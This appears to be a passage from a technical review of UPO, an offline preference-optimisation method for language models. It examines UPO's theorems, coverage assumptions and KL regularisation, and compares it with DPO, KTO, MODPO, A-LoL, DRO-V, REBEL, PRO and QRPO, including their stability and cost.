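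The GPT-4 comparisons by Badrinath and colleagues allow a rough check of how closely the SFT model matches the data. A policy that reproduced the distribution of chosen responses would beat a chosen response half the time. One that reproduced the mixture of chosen and rejected responses would win at least 25% of the time, because half its answers would be like the chosen ones and would win half their comparisons. The SFT model won 41.4% of comparisons for LLaMA-13B and 38.4% for LLaMA-7B, which is compatible with the mixture. It won 24.5% for Pythia-6.9B and 22.6% for Pythia-2.8B, with margins of error just under four points. The Pythia models could match the mixture only if GPT-4 almost never preferred a rejected response to a chosen one, which is implausible, so they probably differ from it substantially. The comparison can't show whether the LLaMA models match the mixture, since two distributions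 can differ in many ways and still win equally often.

A developer could remove the mismatch by sampling a fixed set of responses from the reference policy before training, scoring them with R, and applying the weighted term to them. The preference loss would still use the original pairs. This takes one round of sampling but no new human labels, because a program computes the auxiliary reward. Correcting the existing data by multiplying each weight by π_ref/μ is harder, because no one knows the probability that a Reddit user would write a given comment.

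The mismatch may also help when the people in the dataset write better answers than the SFT model, because pulling the policy towards the data then improves it. This benefit comes from imitating good text and doesn't depend on the auxiliary reward.

### Whether training needs a reference model

Badrinath and colleagues list UPO as not requiring a reference model, with the caveat that it needs one if the preference loss does. Both preference losses they used, DPO and KTO, need one because they are built on log(π/π_ref). UPO's algorithm box lists the reference model as an input, and the published loss function takes the reference model's log-probabilities as arguments. Anyone running the method as tested must either keep the frozen model in memory or compute its log-probabilities in advance.

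The weighted term can be computed without a reference model, but only because its responses come from the dataset. The derivation instead samples responses from the reference policy π_ref. With dataset responses, the term no longer keeps the trained policy near π_ref. The factor π_ref/μ would correct for this change, but computing it requires the reference model.

Some preference losses have no reference policy and compare only the model's own log-probabilities for the two responses. UPO would need no reference model if it were combined with one of these losses. However, Yuan, Yu and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that such losses also lose the reference policy's stabilising effect.

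### Coverage

If a response never appears in the data for a prompt, μ and the target are both zero for it, however well it would have scored. The weighted term can only redistribute probability among the recorded responses, which are usually few. If a prompt has one recorded response, the best fit for that prompt alone gives that response probability 1, whatever its weight. If it has two, the weights set only the ratio between their probabilities. For example, advantages of +0.05 and −0.05 lead to probabilities of 62% and 38%.

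Trained models write text that isn't in the dataset, because one network answers every prompt and what it learns from one prompt carries over to others. A model that has seen simple answers to many questions may give a simple answer to a new one. The method relies on this generalisation, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

The method can raise the probability of even a recorded response by only a limited factor. The auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1, so at an exponent of 5 no response can have more than exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of another. If one response in a thousand scores 1 and the rest score 0, the target gives that response a probability of 13%. If the responses differ only in readability, it gets 0.13% under the default reward. The limit is also useful because it keeps the target from depending heavily on responses that are almost absent from the data.

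DPO has no such safeguard. Song and colleagues study it under global coverage, the condition that no policy gives any response more than C times the probability the reference policy gives it. They prove that DPO can fail completely without this condition. Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference policy can produce only two. Suppose the preference rewards DPO learns for these two are both too low by the same small amount δ. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so DPO's loss is at its minimum. But the probabilities of both responses are too small by a factor of exp(−δ/β), and the missing probability goes to the third response, which the data don't cover. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability there. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite.

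RLHF with on-policy sampling needs a weaker coverage assumption. It measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so if the policy shifts probability to a response that is unlikely under the reference policy, it is penalized once it samples that response. Song and colleagues show that if the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β. The reference policy then has to cover only policies within that distance. Their bounds on performance loss are the coverage constant times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error, and the constant for RLHF is never larger than the one for DPO.

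The size of these constants limits how far the result applies to real models. A language model gives every text some probability, so the infinite divergence can't occur. But a response of 100 tokens with an average probability of one half per token has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so C must be at least 10³⁰, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. The constant for RLHF can also be very large, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The mechanism does carry over to practice, where DPO's loss still doesn't change when both responses in a pair lose probability by the same factor.

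In the counterexample, moving the missing 9.5% back to the two known responses, in proportion to their current probabilities, leaves DPO's loss unchanged but raises the log-likelihood of both. Adding any positively weighted likelihood term for those responses to DPO therefore puts the minimum of the combined loss where the third response has zero probability. This effect doesn't depend on the auxiliary reward, so plain SFT on the same responses would produce it too.

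Song and colleagues took a different approach with HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs and adds a reverse KL penalty, estimated on fresh samples that need no labels or scores. (HyPO stands for Hybrid Preference Optimization, which was also UPO's original name, but the algorithms are different.) On Reddit summaries, the KL divergence from the reference policy was 44.9 with DPO and 27.1 with HyPO for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and 69.0 and 49.0 for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. HyPO controls drift from the reference policy, while UPO's likelihood term controls drift from the dataset and needs no sampling.

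*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) changes the penalty itself, by adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio π/π_ref, where KL divergence depends on the average of its logarithm, so it penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses much more severely. With both penalties at strength β, the optimal policy satisfies

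$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-c(x),$$

where c(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Under KL alone the first term is missing, and the ratio grows exponentially with the reward. With it, large ratios grow only about linearly. Take the response with a probability of one in a thousand and a reward of 1, when all others have 0 and β is 0.2. The KL penalty alone raises it to 13%, and the combined penalty to 0.45%.

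This caution helps when rewards are uncertain, because a rare response with a high estimated reward is often one whose reward the model has overestimated. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) proves bounds for chi-squared methods that depend on how well the data cover the optimal policy, rather than every policy. The bounds assume that both responses in each pair came from the reference policy, which isn't true of UPO's data. UPO also needs this protection less for its auxiliary reward, since a program scores each recorded response directly. Classifier mistakes can still distort that reward, but the main risk is in the preference reward, which DPO and KTO infer from labels.

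A penalty cannot supply good responses that are missing from the data. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) observe in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* that guarantees for offline methods need a dataset close to what an optimally aligned model would write. Their method (a third one with that name) combines the recorded pairs with new responses that people label during training. To make those responses more varied, it lowers the likelihood of samples from a comparison policy. UPO's likelihood term instead makes the recorded responses more likely. This suits an offline method, which cannot learn whether an unfamiliar response is good.

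### How firmly DPO holds the policy near its reference

The combined method depends on the preference loss to keep the policy near π_ref, since the weighted term pulls towards the data. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, examine how well DPO does this. Let ρ be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. When ρ is small, DPO's loss is approximately

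$$\log 2-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\rho+\tfrac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2.$$

The linear part favours the chosen response, and the squared part restrains the policy. If the current policy generated the responses, the squared part has the same gradient as the reverse KL penalty, up to a constant. If the reference policy generated them, this holds only while the two policies are similar. As they move apart, the squared part can lower the probability of both recorded responses and raise the probability of unrecorded ones.

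Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among four actions. When β is small, which lets the policy move far from the reference, the gradient of the squared part can point away from that of the KL penalty. To correct this, they multiply each pair's loss by π/π_ref for both responses, so that the recorded pairs stand in for fresh samples. They cap the product of these ratios because it can become very large. The text describes a cap, but the printed formula takes the larger of the product and the limit, which would set a floor. The correction assumes that both policies can produce the same responses and that the reference policy generated the data, so it would not be exact for Reddit comments. It also can't recover responses that no one recorded.

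Yuan and colleagues raise nearly the opposite complaint, that DPO relies on the reference policy too much. Suppose the reference policy's log-probability for the chosen response is 40 lower than for the rejected one, and training has narrowed the gap to 10. With β = 0.1, DPO's gradient on this pair has fallen to 5% of its maximum, although the policy still gives the rejected response a much higher probability. If the reference policy had given both responses equal probability, the gradient would be at 73%. Their fix treats the reference probabilities as equal whenever the rejected response has the higher one, and they report higher win rates.

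Whether DPO makes a mistake here depends on the goal. The optimal policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by a finite factor, so a response that is very unlikely under the reference policy can remain less likely than a worse one. DPO optimizes the RLHF objective, and the fix replaces that objective with another. UPO's likelihood term doesn't address the problem, because it doesn't depend on which response people preferred.

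### The proof for the combined objective

Badrinath and colleagues offer a proof, Theorem A.3, that combining the two terms leads to the intended policy π*, which weighs preferences and auxiliary reward together. The objective in the theorem is

$$L_{\mathrm{pref}}-\gamma'\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{aux}}),$$

where L_pref now stands for a preference objective to maximise. They replace L_pref with a multiple of the expected preference reward and choose γ′ so that the penalty has strength β. This is the RLHF problem with π_aux as its reference policy, so the solution is π_aux multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalised, which is π*. The algebra is correct, but UPO trains on a different objective.

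To begin with, the theorem uses reverse KL and the training loss uses forward KL. Either divergence alone has its minimum at π_aux, but adding a reward changes that. Maximising expected reward minus β times the forward KL gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{aux}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda(x)-r(x,y)},$$

where λ(x) is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. Take an auxiliary target of 0.8 for response A and 0.2 for response B, with preference rewards of 0 and 1:

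| β | Probability of B, reverse KL | Probability of B, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.216 | 0.217 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.447 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.922 |

Forward and reverse KL nearly agree when the penalty is strong, but at β = 0.1, the value in the UPO experiments, forward KL leaves response A with 7.8% of the probability and reverse KL with 0.02%. This difference matters if people strongly reject A, because forward KL keeps probability on responses that reverse KL would let the policy drop.

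The proof also leaves out the preference method's own KL penalty. In the main text, Badrinath and colleagues define a suitable preference method as one that reaches the optimum of reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. In the proof they treat it as maximising reward alone. Keeping the penalty, and using reverse KL for both terms at strength β, gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\alpha A(x,y)}{2\beta}\right).$$

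This is π* with β doubled. The balance between preferences and the auxiliary reward is unchanged, but both move the policy less far from the reference. For example, if the reference policy gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their combined rewards are 0 and 1, doubling β from 0.5 to 1 lowers the probability of B from 65% to 40%. This error by itself is easy to fix by halving β in both penalties.

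Replacing L_pref introduces a larger error. DPO's loss and the regularised reward have the same optimum under full coverage, but they have different shapes, so adding another term can move their optima by different amounts. Suppose the reference policy gives response A probability 0.8 and response B probability 0.2, both have the same auxiliary score, and B's preference reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.1, π* and DPO alone both give B 99.98%. With pairs drawn from the reference policy, adding the weighted term with γ = 0.5 and every weight equal to 1 moves the minimum of the combined loss to a policy that gives B only 21.5%.

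In this example, DPO's gradient with respect to the log-odds of B starts at only about 0.007 and shrinks as B becomes more likely, while the likelihood term's opposing gradient can reach 0.4. The code's division by length largely corrects this, and for responses of 100 tokens the combined optimum gives B a probability of 96%. One pass of training at a low learning rate won't reach any of these optima, but they show that the outcome depends on γ and response length in ways the theorem leaves out.

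### Whether KTO has the RLHF optimum

The main UPO experiments used KTO, so Theorem A.3 also needs KTO to have the same optimum as RLHF. Badrinath and colleagues argue for this in Theorem A.2. Let v be the σ term that each response contributes to the average that KTO maximises. They replace v inside the average with its log-odds, log(v/(1 − v)), which undoes σ. With equal numbers of good and bad responses, z₀ cancels, and what remains is

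$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{good}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{bad}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big]\Big).$$

They conclude that KTO optimises the preference reward in the same way as DPO.

The replacement is invalid because log-odds preserve the order of individual values but not the order of averages. Suppose one policy's two responses have values of 0.6 and 0.6, and another's have values of 0.9999 and 0.1. The first policy has a higher average value (0.60 against 0.55) but a lower average log-odds (0.4 against 3.5), so the two averages rank the policies differently.

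The new expression has no maximum. If people label some response bad more often than good, lowering its probability towards zero raises the expression without limit. DPO avoids this by keeping the σ in its loss, so that separating a pair further than the labels support increases the loss.

KTO's actual objective behaves differently from both. If a fraction q of the labels for a response are good, the objective's expected value for that response is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)σ(β(log-ratio − z₀)), which always rises with the log-ratio when q is above one half and always falls when q is below it. In the example with A and B, people choose B in 73% of comparisons. KTO treats z₀ as a constant when computing gradients, so its objective keeps increasing as probability moves to B, until B has all of it. The RLHF optimum at β = 0.5 gives B 65% of the probability. Theorem A.2 is therefore false, and Theorem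 A.3 doesn't apply to the main experiments even if one accepts its other steps.

In practice, KTO's fading push and UPO's likelihood term balance before B has all the probability, but the balance point isn't the RLHF optimum.

### What the combined loss still guarantees

If a policy minimises the sum of two losses, no other policy can do better on one loss without doing worse on the other. This is true of the policy that minimises UPO's loss for any positive γ. The exact optimum of the weighted term alone is μ multiplied by the exponential weight, and it favours higher auxiliary scores as intended. If the reference policy generated the data, this optimum is the auxiliary target from the derivation, apart from the effect of dividing by length.

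Neither property leads to π*. Badrinath and colleagues derived a loss that does, DPO with a margin equal to α times the difference in auxiliary reward, but then set it aside. Its expected value on each pair is smallest when the log-ratio gap reflects both rewards in the right proportion, so its optimum is exactly π*, whether or not the pairs came from the reference policy. However, it needs pairs that cover every response the policy might give.

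## How other offline methods use graded rewards

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed the margin loss that Badrinath and colleagues derived and then set aside. Its method, MODPO (multi-objective DPO), adds auxiliary scores to DPO's comparison of two responses. Other offline methods learn from one scored response at a time, as UPO's likelihood term does. Badrinath and colleagues give reasons of varying strength for preferring UPO to both kinds of method.

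### Pairs with a margin

MODPO gives the labellers' preferences a weight ω between 0 and 1, and the auxiliary reward a weight of 1 − ω. Let Δ be the chosen response's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), minus the rejected one's, and let ΔR be the same difference in auxiliary reward. The loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\omega}\,\Delta-m\right),\qquad m=\frac{1-\omega}{\omega}\,\Delta R.$$

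With ω = 1 this is DPO. Otherwise, the margin m changes how far apart training should move the two responses. The gap should be wider if the chosen response also scores better, and narrower or even reversed if the rejected response scores better.

A margin loss of this kind has the same optimum as RLHF on the combined reward. Zhou and colleagues prove that β times the log-ratio, minus any fixed function, can still represent every preference reward up to a constant for each prompt, so adding the margin loses no generality.

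Badrinath and colleagues object to the gradient, which is

$$-\frac{\beta}{\omega}\,\sigma\!\left(m-\frac{\beta}{\omega}\,\Delta\right)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The factor σ is always positive, so each step raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, whatever the scores. If the rejected response scores much better, σ approaches zero, so the pair has almost no effect and does not raise the probability of the response the developer wants. For example, if ω = 0.1, the rejected response scores 1 and the chosen one scores 0, then m is −9 and σ starts at about 0.0001.

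This is true of a single label, but the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people disagree. Suppose they prefer A to B 73% of the time, while B scores 1, A scores 0, and ω = 0.2. The margin is −4 when the label favours A and +4 when it favours B, so σ starts at 0.018 and 0.982 respectively. Multiplying by how often each label occurs gives a pull of 0.013 towards A and 0.265 towards B, so the average gradient favours B. Training stops when (β/ω)Δ, measured as A minus B, reaches −3, which is the preference gap of 1 plus the margin of −4, as the combined objective requires.

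This failure occurs in datasets that label each pair once. In such a dataset, 73% of pairs like this one have only the label favouring A, and for them the loss has no finite minimum. The policy can still learn from similar pairs with the opposite label, because one network answers every prompt. A developer can also make the minimum finite by training on both orders of every pair. With weight 0.9 on the recorded order and 0.1 on the reverse, for example, the minimum is at (β/ω)Δ = 2.2 + m.

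In an extreme test, Zhou and colleagues randomised the preference labels in a dataset of long answers to questions and used three rewards, for relevance, factuality and completeness, as the margin. With random labels the preference gap is zero, so only the margin can steer the policy. MODPO reached better trade-offs among the three rewards than RLHF did, though these were measured with the same reward models that had guided the training. This could not have worked if vanishing gradients had left the better-scoring responses without support.

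The vanishing would also be mild at UPO's settings. With α = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the margin αΔR can't exceed 0.5 in size, so σ starts between 0.38 and 0.62. The wrong direction of the step on singly labelled pairs is a more serious problem than its size.

MODPO did well in its designers' safety experiment but poorly in the UPO comparison. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. With labels from two reward models, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of RLHF, though RLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness. Badrinath and colleagues suggest that MODPO benefited in the safety experiment from reward models trained on the dataset's own annotations. Another difference is that the Alpaca model used as the reference policy had generated the BeaverTails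 responses, whereas the UPO data came from elsewhere.

Graded labels can also enter a comparison directly, without a margin. *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues) compares several responses to a prompt at once. It converts their scores into target probabilities, for example with a softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total). The loss is the cross-entropy between these targets and the softmax of β times the log-ratios. For the three readability responses from the earlier example, with β = 0.2, this loss has its minimum at the intended target of 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. No response needs the label "chosen", so a good score raises a response's probability directly. The dataset must contain several scored responses per prompt.

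### What the ranking theorem proves

Theorem A.1 gives the bound mentioned in the background: an exact ranking of n responses takes about n log n comparisons, while scoring them takes only n measurements. For 1,000 responses, the minimum is about 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, against 1,000 scores. The bound assumes that each pair is chosen after seeing the earlier results. A dataset fixed in advance can need more comparisons, because it must include every pair of neighbours in a ranking that is still unknown. In the worst case, that means all 499,500 pairs.

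Two assumptions weaken the conclusion. First, counting only the measurements assumes that a score takes no more effort to obtain than a comparison. That is reasonable for textstat, but when people have to judge a quality, a consistent rating can take more effort than a choice between two answers. Second, the theorem assumes no generalisation between responses, the weakness noted in the background. If reading difficulty depended only on sentence length and word length, a modest number of comparisons would be enough to estimate how much each matters and so rank all 1,000 responses approximately.

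The theorem is a reason not to convert scores into chosen-or-rejected labels and run plain DPO on them. It doesn't apply to MODPO, because MODPO's margin contains the numerical scores of both responses.

### Learning from one scored response

*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu et al., 2023) starts from the gradient of the expected reward. This gradient is an average over the current policy's responses. Estimating it from the reference policy's responses instead requires multiplying each response's contribution by its importance weight, π/π_ref. A response that the current policy gives twice as often as the reference policy does therefore counts double.

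Importance weights for long texts vary wildly, because each is a product over tokens. If every token of a 100-token response becomes 5% more likely, the weight is about 130. Baheti and colleagues therefore clip the weight to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Their method, A-LoL (Advantage-Leftover Lunch), follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\!\left[A(x,y)\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

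Badrinath and colleagues argue that the importance weight makes this gradient noisy and that UPO avoids the problem. The argument applies fully only to unclipped weights. With ε = 0.2, clipping keeps the weight between 0.8 and 1.2, and a 100-token response reaches the upper limit if its token probabilities rise by an average of 0.2%. Clipping then removes most of the correction for the policy's drift, which leaves something close to likelihood training weighted by the advantage. Baheti and colleagues also test a version that sets the importance weight to 1.

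Like UPO, A-LoL averages over the dataset instead of the reference policy's responses. Baheti and colleagues justify this by noting that the reference policy learned to imitate that dataset. Unlike UPO, A-LoL trains its value network on the scores of the reference policy's own answers to validation prompts, so a positive advantage means that a recorded response beats what the reference policy would have written. A-LoL discards every response with a negative advantage.

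This addresses the weakness of UPO described earlier, where two insulting answers that both score 0.1 can each get a weight of 1. If the reference policy's answers to that prompt average 0.6, A-LoL computes an advantage of −0.5 for both and drops them. Fitting UPO's value on samples from the reference policy would reduce each weight to exp(−2.5), or about 0.08.

One variant of A-LoL replaces the importance weight with a KL penalty, but the formula as printed doesn't limit drift from the reference policy. Its penalty term is β∇log(π/π_ref), which equals β∇log π because the reference policy is fixed. The penalty therefore lowers every advantage by β, however far the policy has moved from the reference.

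Offline PPO applies PPO's clipped objective to a fixed dataset. Badrinath and colleagues give chosen and rejected responses a binary reward, add the auxiliary reward, and call the result aoPPO. PPO's standard objective multiplies the advantage by the importance weight and, separately, by the clipped importance weight, then takes the smaller product. The gradient for a good response is therefore zero once its relative probability has risen by more than ε, whereas A-LoL keeps increasing that response's probability. Badrinath and colleagues point out that PPO's guarantees assume fresh samples.

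Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, avoid importance weights by fitting the optimal policy as a regression. At the optimum, β times the log-ratio equals the reward minus a value that depends only on the prompt. Their method, DRO-V (direct reward optimisation with a value function), minimises the squared violation of this equation:

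$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\!\left[\left(R(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

It trains the policy and the value network together. Expanding the square shows that the policy's loss contains a penalty on the squared log-ratio. This penalty takes the place of the KL penalty, as the squared part of DPO's loss does.

Each of these gradients is ∇log π multiplied by some factor, so they are easy to compare. The table uses the three readability responses, whose advantages are +0.4, 0 and −0.4. It sets UPO's weight exponent to 5, ε to 0.2 and DRO-V's β to 0.2. It leaves out the preference rewards and UPO's γ. For DRO-V, it includes the division by β that Richemond and colleagues apply to the policy's gradient in practice.

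| Method | Factor on ∇log π | Three responses, start of training | Best response, once twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPO's likelihood term | exp((α/β)A) | 7.39, 1, 0.135 | 7.39 |
| A-LoL | A × clipped π/π_ref, if A > 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.48 |
| aoPPO | A × π/π_ref, then 0 past the clip | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0 |
| DRO-V | A − β log(π/π_ref) | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.26 |

UPO's factor doesn't depend on the policy, so its result depends on how often each response occurs in the data. In DRO-V, the factor for each response shrinks to zero when that response reaches its own target. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimum is therefore the same for every data distribution that covers the same responses as the reference policy. In the earlier example of mismatched data, UPO's term gave the simplest answer a probability of 0.46. DRO-V's optimum gives it the intended 0.73, with V at the soft maximum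 of 0.64.

The guarantee depends on the value function. If a prompt has one recorded response and V can take any value there, setting V equal to the reward makes the loss zero without changing the policy. With two recorded responses and the best V, the loss depends only on the difference between them. Like DPO's loss, it doesn't change if both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. DRO-V learns more than this from sparse data only because one network predicts the value for all prompts and has to generalise. An error in V also matters more than it would in on-policy training, where subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. If V is too low, DRO-V treats all the recorded responses as better than they are. In Richemond and colleagues' experiments, DRO-V outperformed KTO on T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters.

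UPO handles preferences better than these three methods, which learn from a single reward and so require a developer with only preference labels to convert each label into a number. A binary reward compresses strong preferences. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the average rewards are 0.73 and 0.27, a difference of 0.46, while the Bradley-Terry gap is 1. At 99%, the difference is 0.98 and the gap is 4.6. A binary reward also gives a response full reward for beating a very poor one. UPO instead trains on the labels with a preference loss, but the sum of its two losses doesn't have the intended optimum either.

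### Losses for numerical rewards from 2025

A developer who has numerical rewards for everything, including a learned reward model for preferences, can use a pair without asking which response won. REBEL, a method from 2024, fits the difference in log-ratio to the difference in reward. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, describe it as a regression, which amounts to the loss

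$$\Big(r_{\mathrm{all}}(x,y_1)-r_{\mathrm{all}}(x,y_2)-\beta\,\Delta_{12}\Big)^2,$$

where r_all is the combined reward and Δ₁₂ is the first response's log-ratio minus the second's. Its gradient changes sign with the error, so the better-scoring response gains probability whenever its lead is too small. This removes the objection to MODPO's gradient on singly labelled pairs.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places many such choices in one framework, which covers DPO, its variants IPO and SimPO, and a version of the basic RL algorithm REINFORCE. The framework treats the loss, the number of responses per prompt, and whether the reward is implicit in the policy or comes from an explicit model as separate choices, so researchers can vary one at a time. A program that scores readability counts as an explicit reward.

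Losses on pairs still don't constrain the overall level of the probabilities. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace this to DPO's regulariser. They show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible pairs and labels, has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first is a likelihood that weights each response by its average win rate minus one half. The second is a penalty that keeps the log-ratios close to one another and uses no labels. In ordinary DPO, the penalty covers only the recorded pairs, so it does not penalise probability moving to responses outside the dataset.

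Their method, PRO, restores the rest of the penalty. For numerical feedback its loss is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{B}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathrm{B}(\sigma(\beta\Delta_{12}))\big)\Big],$$

where s(y) is the response's score minus the mean recorded score, η sets the strength of the penalty, and B(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p. The penalty is zero when the log-ratios of all responses are equal. To avoid summing over every possible text, Guo and colleagues merge all unrecorded responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the recorded responses.

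The hyper response gives the policy a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two recorded responses a probability of 0.4, and training lowers both to 0.3. Their log-ratios are still equal, but the hyper response, which holds the remaining probability, has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, and its log-ratio is now 0.98 above theirs. PRO's penalty therefore pushes probability back to the recorded responses. With long texts, the recorded responses together have almost no probability, so the hyper response's log-ratio stays close to zero. The penalty then acts on each recorded response separately, and for small log-ratios it is approximately quadratic, like DRO-V's.

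PRO's weights can be negative, so it can push the policy away from poor responses, which UPO's exponential weights cannot do. The penalty limits this push if η is large enough, but the penalty's pull has a maximum strength, so no optimum exists if η is too small. The score s(y) also needs a mean for the prompt. If a prompt has only one response, subtracting that response's own score leaves nothing to learn from. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Guo and colleagues report that PRO outperforms existing methods with pairwise, binary and numerical feedback.

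Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) fixes the level by making the partition function Z(x) known in advance. Its starting point is DRO-V's equation, with β log Z(x) in place of a learned value. Matrenok and colleagues replace the reward by its quantile R_q, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. The sum over all possible texts then becomes a simple integral:

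$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

The loss is

$$\left(R_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}.$$

With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so a response at the 77th percentile should keep its probability, and the best response should become about ten times as likely. Each recorded response has its own target, so the method doesn't need a partner response or a value network. It does need samples from the reference policy for every prompt, which a developer generates and scores once before training. Matrenok and colleagues found that more samples gave better results.

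They justify the quantiles by arguing that Z is hard to estimate directly. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples, because extremely rare high rewards dominate the average. Z is much easier to estimate for the auxiliary rewards in UPO, because they lie between 0 and 1. Even if only one response in a thousand scores 1 and the rest score 0, a thousand samples estimate the average of exp(5R) with a typical error of about 13%. For such a reward, a developer could estimate Z directly and keep the original scores.

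That would suit the safety reward better, because quantiles discard the distances between scores. Suppose 99 of 100 reference responses are harmless and score between 0.998 and 0.999, while one is an insult and scores 0.4. The insult's quantile is 0.01, and the harmless responses' quantiles range from 0.02 to 1. Training would then mostly follow meaningless differences among harmless answers. Matrenok and colleagues allow a further transformation of the quantile to change the shape of the reward, but a fixed transformation gives this prompt's answers the same set of rewards as it would if they were all harmless.

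Programming suits QRPO better, since the share of tests a program passes is a meaningful score. On LeetCode problems, Matrenok and colleagues report average pass rates of 20.9% for the starting 8-billion-parameter model, 26.1% after REBEL, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO. SFT on correct solutions lowered the rate to 18.8%. Other methods that imitate high-scoring text could have the same problem, although UPO differs in using graded weights and a preference loss.

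### Requirements compared

Badrinath and colleagues list both offline PPO and UPO as needing no reference model, but offline PPO's importance weight still needs the probabilities of an earlier policy.

| Method | Response pairs | Reference probabilities | Importance weights | Value function | How preferences enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPO with KTO | No | Yes | No | Yes | Labels, in a separate loss |
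| MODPO | Yes | Yes | No | No | Labels, in the same loss |
| A-LoL | No | Yes | Yes, clipped | Yes, fitted on reference samples | Part of the reward |
| aoPPO | No | Yes, or an earlier policy's | Yes, clipped | Yes | Part of the reward |
| DRO-V | No | Yes | No | Yes | Part of the reward |
| REBEL | Yes, without labels | Yes | No | No | Part of the reward |
| PRO | No, but needs a mean score | Yes | No | No | Labels or scores |
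| QRPO | No | Yes | No | No, but needs scored reference samples | Part of the reward |

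## Measurements of training stability and sampling cost

Badrinath and colleagues compared UPO with offline methods, and some training runs broke down with three of them (aoPPO, A-LoL and DRO-V). They saw no breakdowns with UPO and count this among its main advantages. They also argue that UPO needs almost no more computation than KTO, whereas RLHF would have occupied their hardware for weeks. They measured the computation for UPO but only estimated it for RLHF.

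### Failed runs and gradient norms

A run fails when the loss grows without limit or becomes NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity). A NaN in the gradient usually spreads through the whole model at the next update, and the developer has to restart from an earlier copy. Badrinath and colleagues report occasional NaNs or exploding losses with aoPPO and A-LoL, often when safety had a larger weight than readability. A-LoL failed more often and needed extra tuning of its clipping. Some DRO-V runs failed in the same way. Badrinath and colleagues give no failure counts. They suspect that the importance weights and the rarity of unsafe responses caused the aoPPO and A-LoL failures, but they did not test either explanation.

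They measured DRO-V's gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient across all the model's weights. Over the first 100,000 examples, it averaged 899, 1,057 and 2,037 on the Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and 245 and 268 on the LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. The norm grew with model size within each family, and they worry that it will keep growing in larger models. But the largest model had less than a third of the smallest one's norm, so the model family mattered more than size.

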